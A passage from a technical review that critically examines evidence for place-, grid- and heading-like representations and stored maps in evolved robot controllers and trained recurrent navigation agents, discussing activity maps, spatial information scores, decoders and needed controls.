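Floreano and Mondada were probably right that the robot did more than react to its current sensor readings, but their evidence doesn't show that it used a map.

### Controllers that had to remember the way home

In evolved models of path integration, a simulated insect visits a few points and must then return to a nest that it can't sense. *Evolving a Neural Model of Insect Path Integration* (Haferlach, Wessnitzer and colleagues, 2007) compared its network with an even smaller one that Vickerstaff and Di Paolo designed in 2005. Vickerstaff and Di Paolo replied with a short comment on the compass signals, *Regarding Compass Response Functions For Modeling Path Integration* (2008).

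The 2005 network had two compass sensors, which gave the cosine and sine of the heading θ, and a speed sensor. The best version had twelve connections and no units at all between the sensors and the motors. It reached the nest in 992 of 1,000 test trips. With so few parts, the researchers could read the method off the wiring. The network added up x and y, its distances east and north of the nest, by the usual path-integration sums, and it steered by the rule

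turning rate ∝ x sin θ − y cos θ

If the agent is 3 m east of the nest and faces north, its turning rate is positive, so it turns left until it faces west, toward home. Haferlach and colleagues identify this as the bi-component model of path integration, which Mittelstaedt and Mittelstaedt proposed in 1973.

The network stored the home vector's x and y as the strengths of two connections, so someone who recorded only the units would have missed it. In this type of network, signals can change a connection's strength during a trip, which also lets the network multiply two quantities, such as speed and compass direction.

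Both stored values leaked, which by itself would have distorted the direction home. The evolved network compensated with a second pair of connections that weakened over time, reducing the effect of each new movement by roughly as much as the effects of earlier movements had already faded. The home vector shrank, but its direction stayed approximately right.

Networks with fixed connections did worse. The best had six internal units and 24 connections. At constant speed it got home in 989 of 1,000 trips, but by loops and zigzags. The researchers left this network largely unexplained despite its small size. No fixed-connection network handled varying speed.

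Haferlach and colleagues used three "direction cells" as the compass, with preferred headings of 60°, 180° and 300°. Their evolved network has nine internal units: a memory unit for each direction cell and six steering units. Ignoring the squashing function and a very slow leak, the memory unit for preferred heading θ_j holds

m_j = total of (distance moved × cos(θ − θ_j))

After a 3 m walk east, the three totals m_j are 1.5, −3 and 1.5. Together they give the position, though no single total does. Two-thirds of the sum of m_j cos θ_j is the distance east, 3 m, and the same formula with sines gives the distance north, 0 m. During the return, a steering unit becomes active only when its direction cell and at least one memory unit are both active. This turns the agent away from the directions it travelled on the way out.

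The researchers restricted how this network could evolve. Early runs found no acceptable solution, so they required each direction cell to connect to at least one memory unit and at least one steering unit. They also penalised spiral paths and, in a second stage, reduced fitness slightly for every unit and connection. The weights and remaining wiring still evolved, but the researchers had already given the network somewhere to add up each direction.

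A wheeled robot driven by the network ended up 47 cm from its starting point on average over eight runs. Haferlach and colleagues attributed much of the error to the robot's wheel sensors, which misjudged a full turn by 3°. In simulation, adding direction cells improved homing. The benefit levelled off at five to seven cells without noise but continued beyond that with noise, much as larger rings hold a heading more steadily.

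The direction cells in Haferlach and colleagues' model have a cosine response, since the formula given is the dot product of two direction vectors, although the paper presents them as more realistic than a sinusoidal compass. As written, the two models differ more in the number and arrangement of their compass signals than in the shape of the response. Response shape does affect the results of evolution. The best 2005-type network got home in only 40% of trips with a straight-line approximation to the cosine, and in 6% with narrowly tuned head-direction cells.

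These networks provide much better evidence of a stored position than the battery robot does, since nothing at the nest guided the agent back. The researchers can also identify where the home vector is stored and how it controls turning. However, both networks received an absolute compass heading as an input, so they never had to maintain a heading themselves, and their evolution doesn't show whether a small ring attractor can arise without being designed. The compass also supplied the allocentric frame in which they stored the home vector.

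### Fifty units in a maze

A larger evolved controller was harder to interpret. In *Neuroevolution of a Recurrent Neural Network for Spatial and Working Memory*, Zou, Scott and colleagues (2021) evolved a simulated robot to visit four reward sites in a maze, ideally without repeating a path. Its network had 91 inputs (80 of them camera pixels), 50 fully connected recurrent units and two motor outputs. Evolution set 7,150 weights, about 70 times as many as in Floreano and Mondada's robot.

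Zou and colleagues divided the maze into 110 rectangles of 8 by 10 cm and averaged each unit's activity in each rectangle. No single unit showed a clear place signal. Some were active nearly everywhere, others were quiet, and others oscillated. But when the researchers compared the pattern across all 50 units with average patterns from earlier trials, they identified the correct rectangle 58% of the time. The average error was 3.1 rectangles, or about 25 cm.

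This is a position code spread over the whole population, at least in the weak sense that an observer can decode position from it. Zou and colleagues don't compare this decoding with predictions from the 91 raw inputs. The maze had landmarks on its walls, so the camera alone may have revealed much of the robot's location. Doors also prevented backtracking, which limited the sequences of places the robot could pass through.

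To find out what the robot depended on, Zou and colleagues shuffled parts of the system at every time step. The intact networks scored an average of 3.65 out of 5. Shuffling the proximity, acceleration or camera readings lowered this to between 3.2 and 3.5, but none of these drops was statistically significant. Shuffling the input, recurrent or output weights lowered it significantly, to between 2.8 and 3.0. They concluded that the network's internal dynamics mattered most and suggested that its units had mixed selectivity, combining several kinds of input.

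Most of the robot's score is not evidence of spatial memory. With its output weights constantly scrambled, the robot could hardly use anything its network had learned, yet it still scored more than three-quarters as much as the intact robot. The doors guided it, and a separate obstacle-avoidance routine kept it off the walls. The evolved network did improve performance. The sensor tests are also weak because the researchers scrambled only one kind of sensor at a time, so the robot could still rely on the others.

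The population's activity carried some information about the robot's next move. Before the first junction, the researchers could predict with 41% accuracy which of four paths the robot would take, compared with 25% by chance. On the way back, they could not tell which of two paths it had just taken. Zou and colleagues argue that the network must have stored this anyway, since avoiding repeats depends on it. Their method matches activity to the nearest average pattern and could miss a signal that makes up a small part of the total activity. But the robots did repeat paths, so their memory of past visits may have been poor.

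### When the inputs already contain the answer

Some evolved networks receive ready-made spatial signals as inputs. In *NEAT-NC*, Meliani, Slimani and Khoulji (2026) trained recurrent networks with NEAT, an algorithm that evolves a network's wiring along with its weights. Each network had 21 inputs named after brain cells: nine "border cells", nine "place cells", two "head-direction cells" and a "speed cell".

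The simulator computes these inputs from the true coordinates of the agent, the goal and the obstacles. The "place cells" mark where the goal lies relative to the agent when the goal is close enough. The "head-direction cells" give the sine and cosine of the angle between the agent's heading and the direction of the goal. Unlike the brain cells they are named after, neither indicates the agent's own location or its heading in the world.

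The networks reached the goal in 93%, 100% and 70% of runs in three environments. A standard version of NEAT reached it in 23% to 66% of runs, but it had no recurrent connections and received only eight distance readings, without the direction of the goal. The gap may come largely from that missing information. Meliani and colleagues did not analyse the evolved networks' internal units. A unit that tracked the direction of the goal would not be evidence of learned spatial representation, because the networks received that direction as an input, just as the 11-neuron rover received its own coordinates.

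### What one recorded network proves about others

Floreano and Mondada analysed the best network from one evolutionary run. They repeated the evolution from different starting weights and got comparable performance in 150 generations, but they don't report whether any unit in the new network had a map like v_h4's. The unit's number wouldn't carry over, because swapping two hidden units together with all their connections leaves behaviour unchanged. Any of the five hidden units, or several at once, could do the same job.

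A complete account of one network can prove that a mechanism is possible. It can also refute a claim that the task requires some other mechanism, as the 2005 path integrator does for the claim that a home vector must be held in the activity of internal units. It is very weak evidence of how common the mechanism is. A mechanism that arises in only 5% of evolutionary runs has a one in twenty chance of appearing in the single run someone analyses. If five independent runs all contained it, a true share below about 55% would be unlikely, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05.

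The solutions that evolved controllers reach can vary widely. When Haferlach and colleagues gave their agents two cosine-type compass signals instead of three direction cells, the resulting network stored separate components of the home vector and used different parts of its circuit to steer home from different quadrants. Zou and colleagues' five best robots differed in which path they tended to take next. The surroundings also affect how well the evolved robots perform. When Floreano and Mondada added small obstacles to the arena, almost 1,000 hours of evolution produced robots that could reach the charger from only a very few starting positions.

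Even the recorded network was observed only in the situations that someone tried. A network's weights are more useful than recordings, because anyone with the weights can calculate its response to any set of readings. Haferlach and colleagues printed their evolved weights and biases. Floreano and Mondada's paper gives the settings of the evolutionary runs but not the winning network's 102 weights and biases. With those values, a reader could work out how much of v_h4's map came from the two light sensors and simulate a return in which the lamps go out halfway.

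## Activity maps of single units in trained networks

In most recent work on place-like and compass-like units, researchers train networks by gradient descent instead of evolution. The training algorithm calculates how each weight affects an error or an expected reward, then adjusts all the weights slightly to improve it. Afterwards, researchers record every unit as the agent moves and map its activity. These maps are easy to make and often striking, but very different mechanisms can produce the same map.

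### How to make a map and score it

An activity map divides the arena into small squares, or bins, and shows a unit's average activity in each one. The average is the unit's total activity over all the time steps the agent spent in that bin, divided by the number of those steps.

The division matters because agents spend more time in some places than in others. Suppose an agent spends 800 steps in an arena with four bins, and the unit's total activity is 40 in each bin. The totals suggest no preference, but the averages show that the unit is four times as active in C and D as in A:

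| Bin | Steps | Share of time p(x) | Total activity | Average r(x) | r(x)/r | Contribution to I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.5 | 40 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| B | 200 | 0.25 | 40 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 100 | 0.125 | 40 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.25 |
| D | 100 | 0.125 | 40 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.25 |

The last column uses the spatial information score, which Skaggs and colleagues introduced in 1992 for recordings from the hippocampus:

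I = Σ p(x) (r(x)/r) log₂(r(x)/r)

Here r is the unit's average activity over the whole recording, 160/800 = 0.2. Bin A contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × log₂ 0.5 = −0.25, and the four contributions add up to 0.25 bits. A unit with the same average activity in every bin scores zero. A unit active only in C would score 3 bits, while one active only in A would score 1 bit, because the agent spends half its time in A and the unit's activity therefore narrows down its location less.

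Some researchers multiply the score by r to get bits per time step, which gives 0.05 in the example (e.g. Lin, Yiu and Leibold, 2025, *Emergence of spatial representation in an actor-critic agent with hippocampus-inspired sequence generator*). The two versions can rank units differently. If two units have maps of the same shape but one is ten times as active, their scores are equal before multiplying by r, but the more active unit scores ten times as high afterward.

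### A compass that training produced

The theory of small rings left open whether a learning algorithm would produce one. *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system* (Cueva, Wang and colleagues, 2019) described a trained network that formed a ring, though with 100 units instead of four. The units started with random connections to one another. The inputs gave the starting heading and the turning speed at each 25-millisecond step, and two output units were trained to produce the sine and cosine of the current heading for 500 steps, or 12.5 seconds. Training penalised errors and high activity. After the agent turned, the inputs no longer gave its current heading, so any unit that tracked the heading had to rely on the hidden state.

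Cueva and colleagues plotted each unit's activity against heading on one axis and turning speed on the other. Twelve units were silent, and the other 88 fell into two types. "Compass" units responded to heading but hardly at all to turning speed. "Shifter" units responded to both, and some were more active in clockwise turns and others in anticlockwise turns. Within each group, the preferred headings covered the whole circle.

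The connections matched these labels. Compass units excited other Compass units with similar preferred headings and inhibited those with opposite ones, as in a designed ring attractor. Clockwise Shifters excited Compass units whose preferred headings lay slightly clockwise of their own, and anticlockwise Shifters excited those slightly anticlockwise. This is the standard scheme for moving the bump, but here it arose through training rather than design. The Shifters also inhibited the Compass units behind the bump. Cueva and colleagues predicted that flies have such connections, which no experiment had yet observed.

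The researchers then cut connections while the simulated agent held a constant heading. Without the output of the clockwise Shifters, the stored heading drifted anticlockwise. The Compass units still held the bump when both sets of Shifters were disconnected, but it disappeared when they cut the Compass units' outputs. The groups identified from the activity maps therefore had different functions.

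A network trained on slow turns had more Compass units, and one trained on fast turns had more Shifters, so a count of "cell types" in a trained network partly reflects the movements used to train it. The result shows that ordinary training can produce a ring without a designer's help. It doesn't establish a minimum size, and the four-unit rings that Noorman and colleagues worked out in 2024 suggest that 100 units is far more than necessary.

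### Grid-like units and the choice of targets

Grid cells, in the entorhinal cortex next to the hippocampus, fire at places that form a triangular lattice. Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained 100 units to report an agent's x and y coordinates from its speed and direction. Some units became most active in several evenly spaced patches of the arena, called fields. Others were active in parallel bands or along a wall, and most of the rest had stable but irregular maps. The wall-related maps appeared first in training. The lattices were rectangular in a square arena and closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal ones. In rats, grid cells often form triangular lattices even in square boxes.

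Later networks produced more convincing triangular grids, but many of them learned to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells instead of coordinates. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete argued in 2022 that the grids depended on how researchers designed these targets. Grids appeared when each target cell had a single field shaped like a difference of Gaussians (a central peak with a shallow dip around it) and all the fields had the same width, within a narrow range. Such a field consists mainly of waves of about one length, so units that reproduce many of these targets efficiently tend to have activity that repeats at that length. On this view, path integration alone does not produce the grids, because the targets already determine their spacing.

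One reply is that grids also appear under other training objectives. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of the theory, describes models in which requiring efficient coding of position is enough to produce hexagonal grids, but their axes point in different directions. Adding path integration aligns the axes. The review also reports that no trained model has been shown to move its grid pattern using units that combine position with direction of movement, as hand-designed models do. Trained grid models therefore lack the kind of evidence that Shifters provided for the compass.

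Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, trained a network of 2,048 units without place-cell targets or coordinates. It learned to predict its next sensory observation from noisy, partly masked observations and its own turning and speed. They counted 307 place-like units and 58 grid-like ones. This answers the objection about targets, but the grids depended on other design choices. They required each unit's outgoing connections to be all excitatory or all inhibitory, as neurons' usually are, and removing this restriction reduced the number of grid-like units from 58 to 3.

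The number of grid-like units also depended heavily on the grid-score threshold Wang and colleagues used. A grid score measures how well a map's pattern matches itself when rotated by 60°. They found 58 units with a threshold of 0.3 and 542 with a threshold of 0.1. Across ten networks that differed only in their random starting point, the 0.3 threshold gave an average of 30 grid-like units, with a standard deviation of 19. The number of place-like units varied much less, averaging 299 with a standard deviation of 5.

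For small controllers, the dispute matters mostly as a reason for caution about classification. Four accumulators can store a position without any periodic unit, so the absence of a grid pattern is not evidence that a controller lacks a position signal.

### Maps in agents that have to reach a goal

A controller chooses its own path, unlike a network that only reports its heading or position, and this makes its maps harder to interpret. In 2023, Liu and Borisyuk mapped the activity of units in agents that had learned to find an invisible platform, which was always in the south-east corner of a square arena. The task imitates the Morris water maze, in which a rodent swims through cloudy water to a hidden platform. The agents saw the colour and distance of the walls along 12 sight lines spanning 57° straight ahead. In the version studied most closely, the only landmark was a small poster on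 the north wall.

Liu and Borisyuk recorded a 16-unit layer just after the recurrent layer, which they chose because its maps looked the most compelling. Some units were tuned to one part of the arena and others to one heading. This tuning was clearer in agents that also had to name the quarter of the arena they were in or the wall they were facing. Agents with clearer tuning took direct routes to the platform more often, and the link was stronger for heading than for place. Liu and Borisyuk suggest that heading was more useful because the platform never moved.

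The maps may partly reflect the agents' routes. Liu and Borisyuk smoothed each map by giving nearby steps more weight, but their printed formula divides the weighted sum by the total number of steps in the recording. It should divide by the total weight at each point, to correct for the time the agent spent there. As printed, the formula would give even a unit with constant activity high values along the agent's most-used paths, the same problem as with the uncorrected totals in the four-bin example. The text calls the result a weighted average, so the code may have been correct. Even so, Liu and Borisyuk note that in agents that circled the arena, some maps showed the circles.

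Correcting for time would not separate the effects of place and heading. An agent that always heads for the south-east corner will usually face south-east when it is in the north-west, so a unit that responds only to heading will seem to respond to certain places. Comparing the unit's activity at the same place when the agent faces different ways can separate the two effects, much as Cueva and colleagues separated heading from turning speed.

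A similar problem affects the T-maze network in *Hippocampal representations emerge when training recurrent neural networks* (Jude and Hennig, 2020). The network had 380 long short-term memory (LSTM) units, which are recurrent units with learned gates that control what they store and forget. The agent read the wall colours in four compass directions and heard a tone halfway up the stem, low if the reward was down the left arm and high if it was down the right. The network first learned to predict the next wall colours and then to reach the reward. Its units developed well-separated place fields that together covered the maze, even though the network never received its position or movement as an input.

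Jude and Hennig then compared how strongly each unit distinguished left trips from right trips with how strongly it distinguished two phases of the task, hearing the tone and choosing an arm. For the phases they used the index

(activity at cue − activity at choice) / (activity at cue + activity at choice)

A unit with activity 0.9 at the cue and 0.1 at the choice scores 0.8 for phase preference. Many more units had strong preferences for a phase than for a turn direction, which resembles recordings from rats. However, the agent always heard the tone at one spot and chose at another, five steps further on, so an ordinary place unit with a field at the first spot would also score close to 1. The scores therefore can't show that the units responded more to phase than to place. Playing the tone at different points along the stem would separate the two.

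Other results show more clearly that the units' activity depended on more than place. Of the 163 units with a field at the start of the maze, 59.5% were active there only on trips to one particular arm. When the researchers stopped the agent at the top of the stem, units with fields further along became active although the agent had not moved. A map averages over many visits, so finding this sort of activity requires looking at individual moments.

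### Sparse input and place fields

Lin and colleagues' 2025 agent lets researchers follow how a place field forms. The agent navigates a simulated maze with uniform-looking walls, using first-person images. A vision network reduces each image to 16 channels, and a high threshold keeps each channel inactive about 97.5% of the time, so on average fewer than one channel is active at any step.

Each of the 16 channels feeds a chain of 71 memory units, for a total of 1,136 units. When a channel becomes active, it switches on the first eight units in its chain, and this activity then moves along the chain by one unit per step. The memory's internal connections are fixed, and training changes only the connections into and out of it.

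If one channel responds to a particular corner, a unit about 20 places down its chain is active about 20 steps after the agent sees that corner. If the agent usually takes the same route from there, it is usually in the same part of the maze by then, so the unit's map has a place field. The unit tracks the time since an event, and this time corresponds to a place because the agent repeats its routes. Consistent with this, units further down the chain had broader fields, and their spatial information was highest about 16 steps after the input. When the researchers moved the reward and trained the agent further, the fields also moved.

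Sparse input also improved the agent's performance, but only with this kind of memory. Lin and colleagues compared it with an LSTM of 137 units, chosen to have about the same number of trainable weights, and ran both with and without the threshold on the input:

| Input | Success with fixed chains | Success with LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse (about 2.5% active) | 86% | 56% |
| Dense | 71% | 93% |

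Lin and colleagues suggest that the chains preserve rare, reliable signals for a long time, while an LSTM can accumulate the many weak signals in dense input. The advantage therefore comes from combining the chains with sparse input and isn't a general benefit of sparsity. The memory is also less sparse than its input. Each signal occupies eight units at a time, so up to 20% of the memory may be active on average.

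The LSTM units in the comparison had no localised place fields. But their activity maps came from the agent with dense input, so the two agents differed in both memory and input, and the maps alone can't show which difference was responsible for the lack of place fields.

To test whether spatially informative units mattered, Lin and colleagues scrambled the output weights of some units in the layer that reads the memory. Scrambling the 32 units with the lowest spatial information did no harm. Scrambling the 32 with the highest lowered the success rate by 4.9% and lengthened the average trip from 1,065 frames to 2,794. This is better evidence than an activity map, but they measured spatial information in bits per step, which rises with a unit's overall activity. The lowest-scoring units may have been almost silent, so scrambling their outputs could hardly have changed anything. A fairer comparison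 would match the two groups for activity and for the size of their output weights.

### Place-like units without training

In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love (2024) challenge the practice of naming units after their maps. They examined vision networks built to recognise objects, which have no body and no navigation task. They showed the networks views from different positions in a simulated room, and many units resembled place cells, border cells (which respond near walls) or head-direction cells. Such units also appeared in untrained networks with random weights.

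Suppose the robot with two light sensors had a unit that summed their readings with similar positive weights and became active above some threshold. The unit would be active in a patch around the lamp and silent elsewhere, so its map would be a place field even though the network had learned nothing. More generally, nearby positions give similar views, so almost any function of the view varies smoothly across a room, and a threshold can turn that variation into a patch of activity. The view also changes smoothly as the agent turns, which can produce a preferred heading.

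The challenge also concerns what such units contribute. Luo and colleagues removed the most cell-like units and could still decode spatial information from the rest with little loss. They concluded that spatial cell types are inevitable in a complex network and superfluous to spatial cognition. If they are right, finding a place-like unit in a controller is weak evidence that the controller learned to navigate by place, and even weaker evidence that the unit matters.

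*Training recurrent networks to generate hypotheses* (2016) describes networks trained to work out their location, in which a few units had sharp place fields and many were only weakly selective. The more selective units tended to have weaker connections to the output. *Effective computations for hippocampal place cell phenomena in sparse untrained random networks*, a more recent preprint, argues that learned input connections cannot easily explain much of what place cells do in real brains.

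The challenge is strongest for networks with rich visual input and much weaker for the compass network of Cueva and colleagues, whose inputs never gave the current heading. The researchers also plotted the network's 100 units before training and found no pronounced tuning to heading and turning speed, even after stretching the colour scale separately for each unit. A random network can inherit a spatial pattern from its visual input, but it is unlikely to add up its own turns correctly for 12 seconds. Lin and colleagues argue that images from a small room with four differently coloured walls already contain the layout, so they built a maze in which similar views don't reliably come from nearby places.

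The removal result from Luo and colleagues is good evidence that spatial information is widely spread across units, but it is not evidence that place-like units have no effect on the network's output. A new decoder fitted to the remaining units can make up for the loss, while the controller's own output weights stay fixed unless someone retrains it. For example, the heading can still be decoded from eight compass units with evenly spaced preferred headings after one is removed, but all eight may affect steering in the intact network.

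The chance of finding a place-like unit by accident also depends on the network's size. If 1% of random units passed the test for a place cell, a vision network with 10,000 units would contain about 100 of them, while a 16-unit layer would have about a 15% chance of containing at least one. A place-like unit in a tiny controller is therefore somewhat less likely to be a chance find, unless the researchers searched many networks or layers to find it.

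### Controls for an activity map

The obvious control is an untrained network with the same structure and inputs. It should follow the trained agent's recorded path, because an untrained agent choosing its own route will sample different places. Lin and colleagues found that the share of highly informative units grew during training, but their agent's routes changed over the same period. Running the early and late networks along the same path would show how much of the growth came from changes in the weights.

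Another control tests whether a unit's score could be due to chance. In a finite recording, almost every unit scores above zero because its average activity differs a little between bins by chance. Chance scores can be estimated by shifting the list of positions by a random number of steps relative to the list of activities, wrapping the end round to the start, and recalculating the score, a thousand times over. If the real score is 0.25 bits and 200 of the shifted versions score at least as high, the map is weak evidence of any link to position. Shifting the whole list is better than shuffling individual steps because position and activity both change slowly, and a full shuffle removes this pattern and so underestimates chance scores. However, this control doesn't address Luo and colleagues' point, because a random unit that responds to the view really is linked to position and will pass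 the test.

Testing a network in an arena left out of training can help distinguish a unit that tracks position from one that recognises a familiar view. The 2016 networks kept stable fields in every environment tested. When Wang and colleagues changed the layout without retraining their network, its grid patterns broke up in a maze of narrow corridors and merged after a wall was removed, as they do in animals. Real place cells also move their fields between environments, so a map that changes in a new arena isn't automatically a failure, but the new map should stay the same when the agent reaches a spot by different routes and facing different ways.

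## Decoding position and landmarks from the whole hidden state

An activity map shows one unit at a time, so it can miss information about position that is spread thinly over many units, as in the 50-unit maze robot. A decoder can recover this information by combining the activity of all the units.

### Fitting and testing a linear decoder

The linear decoder introduced earlier predicts the position p(t) from the hidden state h(t) as D h(t) + e. The usual way to choose D and e is ridge regression, which minimises

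Σ ‖p(t) − D h(t) − e‖² + λ‖D‖²

One term sums the squared distances between true and predicted positions over all recorded steps. The other term, a constant λ times the sum of the squared entries of D, discourages large weights. Without it, the decoder could fit chance patterns in the recording, for example by giving huge weights of opposite sign to two units that are nearly always active together.

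The test should use episodes (separate trips, each with its own start) that were not used for fitting. Positions and hidden states barely change from one step to the next, so splitting the steps at random gives almost every test step a near-copy in the fitting data. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) fitted ridge decoders to the 512 recurrent units of simulated foraging agents, using the first 75% of each episode for fitting and the last 25% for testing. This avoids most near-copies, although holding out whole episodes is stricter.

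An error in metres also needs a baseline. If an agent spends most of its time in one corner, a decoder that always guesses the agent's average position will look quite accurate. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge in language models, compares each decoder with one fitted to randomly shuffled targets:

error reduction = 1 − (decoder's error / error with shuffled targets)

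A decoder with an error of 0.5 m scores 0.75 if its error with shuffled positions is 2 m. Fitting the same decoder to the controller's current sensor readings gives another useful baseline.

### Position or elapsed time

Suppose an agent always starts at the west end of a corridor and walks east at 0.5 m per step. One hidden unit counts steps, so that h = 0.1t, and the other units never change. The best decoder is x = 5h, and it makes no errors at all on new episodes. Then the agent walks at half speed:

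| Step | h | Decoded x | True x, usual speed | True x, half speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 m | 1 m | 0.5 m |
| 6 | 0.6 | 3 m | 3 m | 1.5 m |
| 10 | 1.0 | 5 m | 5 m | 2.5 m |

The unit never tracked position, but held-out episodes didn't reveal this because they repeated the same walk. To detect this, the researcher has to vary the speed, the route or the starting point.

In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) trained agents to move along a track 200 units long and stop in a reward zone 10 units long. The agents, which had 512 recurrent units in the main example, received their speed at each step, and on half the trials nothing marked the zone. The researchers then tested them at half and double the training speeds. The agents still found the zone, whereas an agent that counted steps would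 have stopped far too early or far too late. The activity pattern from which the researchers decoded location also stayed similar across speeds.

If the recordings already exist, shuffling their labels can help test whether a decoder relies only on elapsed time. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models, where a decoder may respond only to a hidden state's place in the sequence. One of its controls shuffles the true labels among states at the same point in the sequence. For a navigating agent, this means swapping true positions between episodes at the same step number and refitting the decoder. In the corridor, the agent is always 3 m along at step 6, so the swap changes nothing and the new decoder does as well as the old one. This shows that elapsed time was enough to decode position. If routes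 vary and the hidden state really tracks position, the swap should make the decoder much worse.

### The memories of blind agents

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) used decoders to look for the layout of a house, which is harder to store than a position. They trained simulated agents to reach a given point in replicas of real buildings. The agents had no camera or touch sensor. At each step they received the goal's coordinates, their own position and heading relative to the start, a signal that grew more specific near the goal, and their previous action. They could move forward 25 cm, turn 10° either way, or stop.

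The agents received error-free readings of their position and heading, so decoding an agent's current position would show nothing about path integration. But their inputs included no information about walls, so an agent could detect a wall only by trying to move forward and getting an unusual change in its coordinates.

The network had three layers of 512 LSTM units. Each unit keeps two values, so the memory holds 3,072 numbers, far more than a small controller has. In unfamiliar houses, the agents stopped within 20 cm of the goal in 95.1% of episodes. Their path efficiency (the shortest route's length divided by the actual route's, with failures counted as zero) averaged 62.9%. A simple wall-following algorithm scored 46%, even with advance information about which way to turn at each wall. Agents without memory almost never succeeded, and performance improved with memory length up to about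 1,000 steps.

A linear decoder had 98% accuracy at determining from the memory whether the last action had caused a collision. Ten of the memory's 3,072 values were enough for 96%.

To look for a map, Wijmans and colleagues trained a separate network to turn an agent's final memory into a floor plan, a 96 by 96 grid of squares marked as free or blocked. The network made predictions only within 2.5 m of places the agent had reached. They divided each plan's overlap with the true plan by the area the two covered together, and the average score was 32.5%. As a control, they moved an untrained agent along the same paths and decoded its memory in the same way, which gave 12.5%.

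This decoder was a highly nonlinear network with many layers. It could learn what houses usually look like, so when an agent had followed one wall, the decoder often drew a parallel wall to make a corridor. The decoder for the untrained agent could learn the same regularities, so the difference in scores must come from the memories. But a decoder could reconstruct much of the floor plan from a memory that records only the agent's path, since every square the agent crossed is free and a decoder trained on houses can predict much of the rest. Fitting a decoder to the list of visited positions would show how much of the floor plan can be recovered from the path alone.

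The result also didn't clearly carry over to agents with a depth camera. For these agents, the untrained network scored slightly higher than the trained one on overlap (42.9% against 40.1%), but the trained network scored higher on a measure that weighted free and blocked squares equally (61.8% against 53.1%). Wijmans and colleagues suspect that agents build maps only when the task has no easier solution.

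### Giving one agent another's memory

Wijmans and colleagues then tested whether another agent could use the memory. After the first agent reached its goal, they placed a second agent of the same design at the starting point, copied the first agent's final memory into it, and set it the same goal. The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first.

That comparison exaggerates the benefit. Second agents that started with a blank memory, or with an untrained agent's memory, were only 13 points less efficient than those that started with the first agent's memory. Part of the remaining gap exists because the researchers had to leave out the 5% of episodes in which the first agent never reached the goal. The gain is still substantial, and the memory helped equally on the trip from the goal back to the start.

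The second agent saved distance mainly by skipping detours. In a hand-labelled sample, 62% of the first agents' trips included at least one loop out and back, averaging about 8 m. The second agent also crossed new ground. On trips where the first agent had been less efficient than average, the second agent's path was on average 32 cm from the nearest point of the first agent's path, or 55 cm on the return trip. These small shortcuts are consistent with cutting corners on a remembered path, but not with replaying the first agent's moves.

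The second agent had learned to use such memories during its own training, so it is another decoder that produces movements instead of a floor plan. Its success shows that the memory holds information good enough to navigate by, but not that the first agent used this information the same way.

In the later *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025), agents kept their own hidden state each time they returned to the start of a 10 by 10 maze, and they took shorter routes on later attempts. This comparison is more direct because no second network had to learn to interpret the memory. However, remembering which turns had worked would also shorten the route, so this isn't clear evidence of a map either.

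### A pink wall and a planned path

Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied much smaller agents, with 64 units in each layer. The agents had to reach an invisible target at the end of a corridor along the top of a square arena. They could always enter the corridor by a long route. In some episodes they could also take a shortcut through the middle of the corridor's wall, and in the others a pink wall blocked the shortcut. All the other walls were white. The agents saw the walls along 12 sight lines, as in the water-maze study.

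Each agent trained with a fixed probability p, from 0.1 to 0.8, that the shortcut would be open. A higher p gave an agent more practice with the shortcut but less exposure to the pink landmark. By the end of training, agents with p = 0.1 took the open shortcut about half the time, while those with p of 0.3 or more took it nearly every time.

To test for landmark knowledge, Liu and Borisyuk made two activity maps for each recurrent unit, one from 50 episodes with the shortcut closed and one from 50 with it open. The difference between the maps was the unit's landmark score. In most agents the average score fell early in training, while the units' place maps were becoming clearer. It fell less in agents that saw the pink wall more often. Later, agents with more shortcut practice had higher scores than those agents, and scores rose along with shortcut use. Liu and Borisyuk conclude that using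 a landmark to choose a route strengthens its representation more than seeing it often does.

The test can't separate the landmark from the shortcut, because the pink wall disappears exactly when the gap opens. Opening the gap changes the distances and colours that the agent sees, and also where it goes. A unit that responded to the gap, or to the agent's heading on the way to it, would get a high landmark score even if it didn't respond to pink. Painting the closed wall white in some test episodes would separate the wall's colour from the gap.

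The study's best-known finding is that the agents' hidden states on the way to the shortcut and on the way to the long entrance moved apart during training, even though many of the agents' positions were similar. Liu and Borisyuk compared the hidden states from all steps before an agent entered the corridor. They measured how far apart the two sets were with the Wasserstein distance, which pairs states in one set with states in the other so that the total distance between paired states is as small as possible.

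Better agents behave differently and so see different things, which alone could have increased the separation. To control for this, the researchers replayed one agent's actions through all the networks at every stage of training, so that every network received the same views. The separation still grew. They concluded that the agents encoded the planned path rather than their immediate location, and that the code was distributed across the whole population rather than carried by single units.

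The replay rules out changes in behaviour as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that the networks encoded a plan. Even at the same spot, an agent on its way to the shortcut usually faces a different way from one going to the long entrance, so the two sets also differ in heading and view. Networks that became more sensitive to heading or view would separate the two sets better. The networks also weren't choosing the route during the replay. A stronger test would be whether, among steps with the same position, heading and view, the hidden state predicts the route better than the current readings do.

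The contrast with location is also overstated. The same study found many single units with clear place maps, which settled early in training, so the hidden state evidently carried information about location too. The route signal was spread unevenly across the population, and units with high landmark scores contributed more to the separation than the others, even in episodes without the pink wall. Liu and Borisyuk didn't silence these units to test whether the agents needed them.

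### How much evidence there is on landmarks

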